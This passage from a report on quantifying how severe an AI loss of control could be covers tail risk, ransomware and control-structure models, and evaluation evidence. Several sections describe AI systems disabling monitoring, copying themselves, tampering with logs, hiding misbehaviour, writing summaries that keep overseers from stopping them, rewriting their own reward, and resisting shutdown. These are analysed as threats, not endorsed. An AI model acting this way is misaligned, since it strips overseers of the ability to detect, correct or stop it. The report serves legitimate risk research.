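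In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the working paper behind his reply, Pindyck (2010) accepted that the distribution may well have a heavy tail but argued that the value of an extra dollar must have an upper limit. That limit might be as high as the value of a human life, or some large multiple of it, but any limit makes the expected value finite, however heavy the tail is.

He compared two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. In his simple model, consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its original level when the temperature rises by T degrees. With η = 2 and no limit, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13 times its present value with the thin tail and infinite with the heavy one. Working through his formulas with different limits gives these results:

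| The value of an extra dollar stops rising when consumption has fallen to | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's level | 10 | 8 |
| 9% | 13 | 13 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | about 300 |

The thin tail gives the *higher* figure in the top row because it has more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concluded that knowing whether a tail is heavy or thin gives little guidance by itself.

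The bottom rows support Weitzman. He had already written in 2009 that adding a limit removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the limit is set. With the heavy tail, moving the limit from 9% to 0.1% of today's consumption multiplies the answer by more than 20. Pindyck and Nordhaus are right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic formula, but a limit makes the answer reliable only if there is a good reason for choosing it.

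### Harm capped by the world's population

If an estimate counts only people alive today, the death toll from a loss of control can be at most about 8 billion. The mean is therefore finite, but it can still depend heavily on the tail.

Nordhaus describes a way to check for this, using building codes as an example. Planners first calculate how far from a fault buildings should be, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They then repeat the analysis with rarer and larger earthquakes. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, they can ignore the rest of the tail.

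The table below does the same for deaths, using a Pareto distribution that starts at one death. It counts every event above the cutoff as if it were the size of the cutoff. The exponents are only illustrations, since estimating one from incident data is a separate problem.

| Tail exponent | Mean deaths, cutoff at 1 million | Cutoff at 1 billion | Cutoff at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
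| 1 | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 63,000 | 179,000 |

With an exponent of 1.5, leaving out the largest events makes no visible difference to the mean. With an exponent of 0.5, the mean keeps growing as larger events are included, up to the limit set by the world's population. The estimate then again depends on the probability of the worst outcome, because half of the final mean of 179,000 deaths comes from a 1-in-89,000 chance that everyone dies.

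Nordhaus uses the term "weak tail dominance" for results that depend strongly on the tail but eventually converge, and "strong tail dominance" for results that never converge. If the harm from loss of control is capped, estimates of its severity can only show weak tail dominance.

When losses are measured in dollars, people disagree about the cap, because it depends on the price of a life and on whether future generations count. Weitzman's warning about limits therefore applies here too. The mean is finite, but it rises in proportion to the disputed cap.

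His argument about learning from limited data also partly applies here. A run of harmless events can lower a reasonable estimate of q but can't reduce it to zero, and the remaining probability depends partly on the estimator's initial assumptions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an estimator calculates a q of one in a million. With the prices above, the worst class would then contribute only $550 million to the mean, and the estimator could ignore it, but the calculation might be wrong.

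Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For the worst-class probability, X is the worst outcome and every term assumes that a loss of control has already occurred. Say there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and that q would be 1% in that case:

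q = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The result is 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility of error. If q is 10% when there is an error, the result is about 101 in a million, and the worst class contributes $56 billion to the mean instead of $550 million. Lowering the original calculation's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change either result.

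In an extreme example from particle physics, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics or the calculation is far larger than that, so nobody can be that confident.

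An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

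To estimate the chance of error more carefully, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model includes the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies, and the calculations give the chance of a collision. Loss of control has no comparably tested theory. If the three probabilities were 90%, 80% and 99% (again, made-up numbers), the argument would have a 29% chance of being unsound. If q were 1% if the argument was unsound, the overall q would be at least 0.29%, however small the calculated figure was.

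An error in an argument can make its estimate too high or too low, but if the estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises it. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers extremely high estimates, such as a 99.9999% probability that a loss of control ends in extinction. It changes middling estimates only slightly unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong.

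A second, independent argument makes an estimate more reliable. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. But if both arguments assume that people will notice a dangerous AI system in time, that one assumption, if false, can make both unsound.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Pascal's mugging is the problem that taking tiny probabilities seriously would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. The claimed probabilities are usually for disaster overall. For disasters caused by a loss of control, q can only be higher than the overall probability, because q is the probability of disaster once control has already been lost. None of this shows that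 the experts' values are accurate.

### Why insurers can price hurricanes

A large variance in severity mainly means that an estimator needs more data, or a good model to make up for the lack of it. Hurricane losses also vary enormously, and insurers still price them, which is good evidence that a large variance doesn't make severity impossible to estimate.

The amount of data needed to estimate the mean depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. When the ratio is ten, as it is at q = 1%, an estimate from records alone needs about 10,000 independent events to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean. About 100 of these events would end in the worst outcome. If that outcome is human extinction, nobody could collect this data, because no one would survive the first such event.

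Insurers can combine records of losses and data on past storms with models of wind, flooding and building strength. Because hurricanes form every year, insurers can then test the models on the next storm. Their contracts limit what they pay for each building, they pass some of the risk on to other insurers, and they can raise their prices if they find they have been charging too little.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a basic insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

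X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is a loss drawn from the same distribution. An insurer has to know something about that distribution before using the model. In the two-class calculation, the distribution consists of the two harms and q, so the insurer has to get q from somewhere other than the model. The model also assumes that events keep happening after a large loss, which isn't true after an extinction.

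In most established fields, according to Carpenter and colleagues, people know roughly what can go wrong and have tested models of how often it does. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs. Advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Someone estimating severity can add a class for "something else", but would have to guess both its probability and its harm. Unimagined routes to extinction are a problem even without an extra class, because they raise q.

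Insurers sometimes estimate their losses from events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues quote a request that US insurers received under a terrorism insurance programme. It described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from the attack, but not how likely it was, so the exercise produces a value for h but not for q.

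People can sometimes estimate the probability of unprecedented events too. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can track asteroids' orbits, and there is evidence of how often large ones have hit the Earth. Weitzman used a rate of one very large impact every 100 million years, or about 1 in 500,000 over two centuries, and he considered such probabilities "almost known". Nobody yet has a comparable way to estimate q from measurements of AI systems.

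## Modelling the path from an AI system's actions to harm

Estimators can't get q, the probability that a loss of control ends in the worst outcome class, from a record of past cases, but they can try to build an estimate from parts. A risk model breaks the path from a hazard to a harm into steps and assigns a number or a judgement to each. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into scenario building, which lays out the steps, and risk estimation, which adds likelihoods and amounts of harm. They found that most published work on AI does the two separately, so people often quantify what is easy to measure instead of what matters most in the scenario.

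Some of the most detailed models of this kind deal with cyberattacks. They show what a risk model needs, and therefore what is missing for modelling loss of control.

### A ransomware model in six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a general method and a set of models that use it. In the method paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, risk is a product of three terms:

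risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that the whole chain of events follows × harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one of them, criminals break into a small company through software that is exposed to the internet. They lock the company's files and steal its data, then demand money for both. The six steps are:

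1. **Choose the scenarios.** SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past, and likely to get worse with AI.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics.
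3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** The figures come from case studies and from records kept by police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** SaferAI picked two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.
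5. **Map the benchmark scores to the factors.** Nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for attackers whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates by simulation.**

The following numbers are invented, and the real model has more factors, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 |
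| Getting in | 60% | 70% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 50% | 60% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 60% |
| Locking the files | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$120 million** | **$454 million** |

No factor rises by more than 25%, but the expected damage almost quadruples. Errors compound in the same way, so if all seven factors were 25% too high, the result would be 4.8 times the correct value.

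The percentages can be multiplied even though the stages depend on one another, because each percentage is the probability that a stage succeeds given that the previous stage succeeded.

The simulation is needed because the experts give ranges as well as best guesses. For a quantity such as the number of groups, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

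If an expert's best guess is 100 groups and the distribution runs from 50 to 900, the mean is 225. Multiplying the best guesses would therefore give too low an average. Instead, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution of annual damage.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The disagreement still makes severity harder to estimate, since harm is a quantity. The total also had a heavy tail, with a mean higher than at least three quarters of the results.

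According to SaferAI, collecting a full set of human estimates for one model takes about $10,000 and eight weeks. For the other models, it had an AI system simulate the experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures.

### What loss of control lacks

An estimate of severity assumes that a loss of control has already occurred, so it doesn't need the first term of the formula. It has to cover what happens afterwards, including whether people notice, whether they can stop the system, and what the system does in the meantime. The ransomware model combines all of this into one of its ten factors, the damage per successful attack, and most of its detail describes how the attack succeeds. A model of severity would have to break that one factor down in detail.

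It would also have to do so with much less data:

| Input | Ransomware | Severity of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| List of stages | MITRE ATT&CK | No comparable catalogue |
| Probability at each stage | Past attacks and case studies | No record of a catastrophic case |
| Harm | Loss figures, which vary by source | Prices that depend on the value of a life |
| Effect of better AI | Expert guesses from two benchmarks | No agreed indicator |
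| Check on the result | Future attacks | Possible for small events only |

The check on the ransomware model is possible, but SaferAI had not made it when it published the models.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such gaps. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so its criticisms come partly from people who built the models. The paper says the lack of historical analogues makes it especially hard to cover every loss-of-control scenario. It also suggests that many current models give a lower bound on risk, because each includes only some of the ways things can go wrong.

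Leaving out scenarios lowers an estimate of total risk, which is a sum, but it can move an estimate of severity either way, because severity given a loss of control is an average. A model that omits mild cases, such as those in which an engineer restores a backup, will overstate the average severity.

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say they designed the method for loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but had tested it mainly on cyberattacks. When SaferAI announced the cyber models, it planned to apply the method to loss of control later. It has since said, in a public reply to a critic, that it is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk.

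### Many narrow questions or one direct question

The same critic questioned whether the detailed method was better even for cyberattacks, and guessed that a simpler one would give better answers. In the simpler method, experts learn what a new AI model can do and then estimate the annual damage directly.

The main objection was that the factors affect one another. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attack, but companies will also spend more on defence as their losses grow, and the easiest targets will eventually run out. In the invented example, AI raises the average damage per attempt from $30,000 to $75,600. If the criminals' profits rose in proportion and the number of groups tripled to 300, the annual damage would be $1.1 billion. If there were instead 120 groups but better defences pushed the overall success rate back down to 6%, it would be $216 million. The $454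 million figure leaves out both reactions, but an expert who answers the direct question can take them into account.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier. It cited research, which it admitted was old, in which people estimated a quantity better by breaking it into parts. If experts answer only the direct question, two of them may have different attacks in mind without anyone noticing. Narrow questions show where they disagree, and the model shows which stage contributes most to the risk, so defenders know what to strengthen. Other people can also check each number.

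The critic accepted that explanations and explicit models help with checking, but objected to treating agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. In the critic's view, experts who agree about every stage but disagree about the total must disagree about how the stages combine, and a model with a fixed structure hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might be imagining different scenarios. It conceded that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they leave out how attackers and defenders react. It wanted to use both methods and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones, but had not yet had the time or money.

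The critic's point about structure is stronger for the severity of loss of control than for ransomware, because people know roughly how a ransomware attack unfolds and know less about how a loss of control would. But a direct answer of 5% for q gives others nothing to check, so it makes sense to ask experts for both a direct answer and a chain of narrower ones. If the direct answer is 5% and the chain comes to 0.05%, either the chain leaves out a route to disaster or the expert hasn't thought through how many things would have to go wrong.

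Adding more links to fill such a gap also adds possible correlations between parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten has 45. Most models assume the parameters are independent, which they say is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Workshop participants warned that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

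They favoured using several different models. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard helping most, the results are still useful for choosing between safeguards, though less so for someone who needs to know q.

### When the system can act on its own safeguards

A fixed chain of events works well for modelling equipment failures, such as a broken pump in a power station, because the failed equipment doesn't respond to attempts to contain the damage. It works less well for an AI system that has escaped control, which might disable its monitoring, copy itself before anyone shuts it down, or persuade an employee to restore its access.

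This makes safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards stand between a loss of control and a catastrophe: monitoring, a shutdown procedure, and a way to find copies. In one case out of ten, the system actively works against them, and each fails 90% of the time. In the other nine, the system is merely faulty, and each fails 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

Someone who tests each safeguard separately will find that it fails 18% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in 0.18³, or about 0.6% of cases. The true figure is much higher:

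0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 7.4%

Almost all of it comes from the cases where the system resists. The individual failure rates are correct, but multiplying them makes q almost 13 times too low.

In principle, a chain can handle this with conditional probabilities. Monitoring fails 18% of the time, shutdown fails 50% of the time when monitoring has failed, and the search for copies fails 82% of the time when both have failed. Multiplying these gives 7.4% again. The second and third numbers are hard to obtain because they require testing safeguards against a system that has already got past the earlier ones.

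A chain also assumes that events happen in a fixed order. But a system that fails to copy itself may later get hold of a password and try again. If engineers block the route in the risk model, the system may find one that the model doesn't contain. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that SaferAI uses, can't contain loops unless someone extends them.

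The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a process in which each breach can make the next one easier. It draws on its author's risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Engineers control an AI agent, managers oversee the engineers, and regulators and courts oversee the company. A capable agent could interfere at any of these levels, for instance by tampering with logs or influencing politics. Even ordinary automation of research could weaken oversight, because fewer employees would be left to report problems.

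A small event could plausibly become a large one this way, but nobody knows how often that would happen. The essay also mentions processes that could keep a small event from growing, such as using AI to improve monitoring, and a severity estimate has to account for both kinds of process.

### Looking for gaps in control

Leveson developed a method for systems in which accidents happen without any part breaking. It has two parts. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding out how that could happen:

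1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as a stop command that comes too late.
4. Work out what could cause them.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the method to AI by linking each part of a control loop to features of AI that could weaken it. For example, a company's coding agent might be able to change a live database, while an engineer supervises it by reading summaries of its work and can stop it at any time. If the agent writes those summaries, they may give the engineer no reason to stop it, even when it should be stopped. In that case the engineer has no effective control, even if the agent writes the summaries as its designers intended and the stop button works.

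A chain of failures might list "the engineer notices" and "the engineer stops the agent" as two separate safeguards. The control diagram shows that both depend on the same summaries, so multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. The diagram also shows delays, during which harm can build up.

STPA doesn't produce a severity figure. The analyst lists possible losses in the first step, from financial loss to human extinction, but no later step calculates how likely each one is or how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple control system and did not fully address cases with self-improving systems or several AI agents. They call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. The worst outcomes in the literature mostly involve AI of that kind.

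### A model with feedback

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a model in which the causes can run in circles. It concerns the AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. Some of their work is cooperative and supports human oversight. The rest is uncooperative, and makes future systems harder to oversee or correct. If u is the uncooperative share, it changes like this:

rate of change of u = γ × (F_u/F − u)

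F_u = (1 − O) × (L + k × u)

F is all the new work that goes into the next generation, and F_u is the uncooperative part of it. L is leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative systems produce by accident. k measures how well uncooperative systems pass on their traits, O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

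Suppose (with invented numbers) that F is 100, leakage is 4, k is 1, and u is 5%, so that uncooperative systems contribute another 5. If developers have fixed 40% of the misbehaviour, F_u is 5.4, which is more than 5% of the new work, so u rises. If they have fixed half, F_u is 4.5 and u falls. O also changes over time, which creates the feedback. Cooperative systems help to find and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative ones help to hide it, so a rise in u can make a further rise more likely.

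Under EleutherAI's central estimates, u starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%, with no sudden handover of control. It crosses 10%, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much as people to AI development. Halving the leakage would keep u just under 10%, while somewhat more pessimistic inputs lead to a takeover by uncooperative systems.

EleutherAI acknowledges that the evidence for several important inputs is weak. The model also treats all AI misbehaviour as if it could pass itself on to later systems, which isn't true today. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence of how the model's parts interact than of what will happen.

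The model doesn't give a severity figure either. EleutherAI says the model doesn't cover whether the outcomes are good overall. A world in which a quarter of AI development work is uncooperative could have many irritating failures or be heading for a catastrophe. The model is least reliable when u is large, which is when the worst outcomes would be decided. It assumes that uncooperative systems hide and reproduce but don't actively fight the others, and that people don't move resources from building AI to suppressing it.

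It can still help with persistence. Among the simulated futures where u ends above 20%, a quarter crossed that level within about five months of AI's contribution matching people's, and another quarter took more than three years. Observed misbehaviour usually rises along the way, but every safe path looks almost the same as a dangerous one. Anyone whose severity estimate relies on people noticing in time should therefore state how much time they assume people will have.

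### A severity of 1.85 out of 10

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, models loss of control with a bowtie diagram. The diagram has threats on the left, loss of control in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may prevent loss of control, and barriers on the right may limit the harm. The preprint estimates a 12.8% probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070. It also reports an "Expected Severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which it describes as conditional on loss of control, and concludes that mitigation would work in most scenarios.

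The preprint publishes all its central inputs in an appendix, so the result can be checked. The recomputation here was done for this report.

The calculation on the left multiplies the probability of each threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail. For an AI system that hides its real aims until it can act on them, this gives

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The six threats add up to 12.4%, slightly below the published 12.8%. The preprint draws its inputs from ranges, some of which extend further up than down. Using the means of those ranges gives 12.9%, so the published figure is consistent with the inputs.

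The right side gives the following results, assuming that a loss of control has occurred:

| Consequence | Probability that all its barriers fail | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Societal and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.925 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 39% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 22.75% | 10 | 2.275 |
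| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |
| **Sum** | **161.75%** | | **14.06** |

The conditional result is about 14.1 on a scale that ends at 10 because the probabilities add up to about 1.6. One loss of control can have several of these consequences, so the sum of the last column isn't an average.

The 1.85 figure combines severity with the probability of losing control, so it isn't conditional on loss of control. The preprint's methods section describes multiplying by this probability, and 14.06 × 0.128 is 1.80. Random sampling may account for the small difference from 1.85.

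A simple test reveals this mistake. If better safety research halved the probability of every threat on the left, the preprint's "conditional" severity would fall from 1.85 to about 0.9. A true conditional severity would stay the same, because nothing would have changed about what happens after a loss of control.

Two rough corrections put the average near the top of the scale. If each loss of control had exactly one of the six consequences, in the same proportions, the average score would be 8.7. If the consequences occurred independently, and each case were scored by its worst consequence (or zero if there was none), the average would be 7.9. Neither is a good estimate of severity, because scores that only rank the outcomes shouldn't be averaged.

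The 22.75% is more useful because it is the probability, given a loss of control, of the class that includes extinction, and it doesn't depend on the scores. The class also includes marginalisation, so the preprint has no separate probability for extinction. But the inputs put almost a quarter of all losses of control in this class, so they don't support the conclusion that the harm would usually be mild.

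The inputs are weak. The preprint often notes that it inferred a figure because its source contained no direct one. It puts the chance that containment of an AI system fails at 60%, based partly on a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

### How independence makes the interval too narrow

The preprint gives a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4% for the probability of losing control and presents the interval's narrowness as a sign of robustness. Such a narrow interval is surprising for a calculation with 23 uncertain inputs on the left side alone. It is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so draws that are too high and draws that are too low mostly cancel out.

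But these inputs are probably linked. The same alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three threats, and if they work badly against one, they will probably work badly against the others. The estimates also come from overlapping sources, which may all be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

If all 23 inputs were high or low at the same time, the 90% interval would run from 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the published interval, with the same range for each input. The right width is probably somewhere between the two. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving only the six threat probabilities together, from their lowest to their highest values, changes the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the published interval.

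Another problem is that the interval for severity, 1.75 to 1.96, is only about half as wide, in relative terms, as the interval for the probability of losing control. If each run of the simulation had calculated severity by multiplying by its own value of that probability, the severity interval should have been at least as wide. The simulation may have used the same value in every run.

For q, the most important assumption is that the barriers on the right fail independently. The preprint places three barriers before the class that includes extinction: a global shutdown, emergency isolation, and international enforcement. It gives them failure probabilities of 70%, 65% and 50%, which multiply to a 22.75% chance that all three fail. If every situation that defeats the strongest barrier also defeats the other two, that chance is 50%. If at least one barrier always holds, it is zero. The preprint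 states this assumption and warns that linked failures could make the consequences worse, but its severity interval includes no allowance for them. Narrowing the range of 0% to 50% would take evidence about how the barriers perform against the same AI system.

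## Using evaluations of AI models as evidence

Much of the evidence about what an AI system might do after escaping control comes from evaluations, which are tests of AI models. An evaluation can measure a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has a choice). A severity estimate must also account for the consequences of the model's actions, which can differ widely for the same test result.

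The same model, with the same evaluation score, can do very different amounts of harm depending on how it is used. Suppose a model deletes data against instructions once in every 10,000 test tasks. At that rate, a company that gives it 100 tasks a day, all on spare copies of its files, would lose a few minutes' work about every 100 days. A company that gives it a million tasks a day on live medical records would have about 100 deletions a day.

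A test of the model alone can't measure several things on which severity depends:

- the access people give the system, such as passwords, money or control of machinery
- how many copies are running, and whether they all fail in the same way at once
- how tightly other systems are coupled to it, so that one failure sets off more
- how fast people notice the problem and stop it

Stix and colleagues focused on outside factors, such as a system's permissions and the setting in which people use it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead examined the evidence about the models themselves.

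### What 19 studies show

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for eight properties that writers on loss of control consider necessary for an AI system to seek power and resist correction. They found 19 studies. Some of these cover more than one property, so there were 25 assessments to make. For each one, three of the authors scored three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the property at all. A model may seem to know that it is in a test when it only remembers the question from its training data.
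- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole property. A short debate in a laboratory covers only part of persuasion.
- **External validity** is whether the result holds outside the test, in real use.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence *speculative*. If a study had no "insufficient" and at least two "reasonable" scores, the property was labelled *highly plausible*, or *highly implausible* if the evidence pointed against it. If the scores were mostly "proceed with caution", the label was *weakly* plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property into a verdict and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change it.

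| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing goals without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
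| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward used in training | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
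| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs to get something else | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. If researchers had so far studied loss of control only with flawed tests, the same rating would fit whether loss of control was very unlikely or nearly certain.

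The published scores add up as follows:

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study has reasonable external validity, and Uuk and colleagues emphasise this weakness most. Under their scoring rule, however, low content validity limits the verdicts more. Six assessments have reasonable construct validity and would have received a "highly" verdict if they had also covered the whole property being assessed, even with no improvement in external validity. A future verdict of "highly plausible" could therefore be based entirely on artificial tests.

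Two studies illustrate how artificial the test conditions can be. One tested 16 models for self-preservation in a crisis where they could protect their goal only by taking a harmful action, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. In the other, models learned to cheat on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some then rewrote their own reward without being trained to do so. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. Nobody knows how often models would do this without first being trained on such tasks.

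The scoring is subjective too. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another statistic, better suited to ratings that are mostly the same, is 0.67. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results.

The main limitation for estimating severity is that the eight verdicts don't produce an overall result. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine them because no tested model shows how the properties work together, and they list the lack of a link to severity as a limitation. Even if all eight properties were "highly plausible", q, the probability of the worst class, could still be 0.01% or 25%.

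### Why the most dangerous abilities are hard to test

Uuk and colleagues warn that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. They don't argue this at length, but an example shows why it may be true. To test with full realism whether a model could copy itself onto other people's servers, pay the bills, and keep running while people tried to shut it down, researchers would have to give it real money, an internet connection and real opponents. If the model succeeded, the researchers would have caused the event they wanted to study.

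Researchers therefore test parts of the task in closed environments. The two studies of autonomous replication in the review did this and reached opposite conclusions. Neither showed a model keeping itself running for long against realistic obstacles. The features researchers leave out for safety, such as access to other people's systems, often determine how much harm would follow.

Some of the missing evidence doesn't require a dangerous model. A company can plant a harmless program on its own network and time how long its staff take to find it and cancel the passwords it uses. The drill measures response speed, which matters a great deal for severity, but it can't show how a capable AI system would react to staff searching for it.

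### What newer models change

The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later results have made some of the verdicts look out of date. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which Uuk and colleagues had judged weakly implausible. In the newer tests, a model has to work out which stage of its development it is in, or find a monitoring program among other files. Because this is a different measure, the result doesn't directly refute the older verdict, but it means we can't safely assume that current models lack the ability.

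The evidence on agency has also changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

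These results make it more plausible that a system could do serious harm. They raise the upper end of the severity distribution, or at least remove a reason for keeping it low, but they don't show how often a loss of control would be that severe.

### A score built from motive, capability and evasion

Huang and colleagues did what Uuk and colleagues declined to do and combined many tests into one number. They started from theories of crime, in which harmful behaviour needs a motive, the ability to carry it out, and weak control. Their version for AI has three factors:

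loss-of-control score = M × C × E

M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability, and E is the ability to evade monitoring. Each factor is an average of three to five aspects, with 13 aspects and 29 tests in all. One test of self-preservation uses dilemmas that a model always answers the same way. The researchers change the dilemmas so that the usual answer threatens the model's survival, then count how often the model switches. The capability tests include fixing real software bugs.

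All scores run from 0 to 1. A model with M = 0.4, C = 0.6 and E = 0.4 would score 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the real models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Because the three factors are multiplied, a model scores low if any one of them is close to zero, even if the other two are high.

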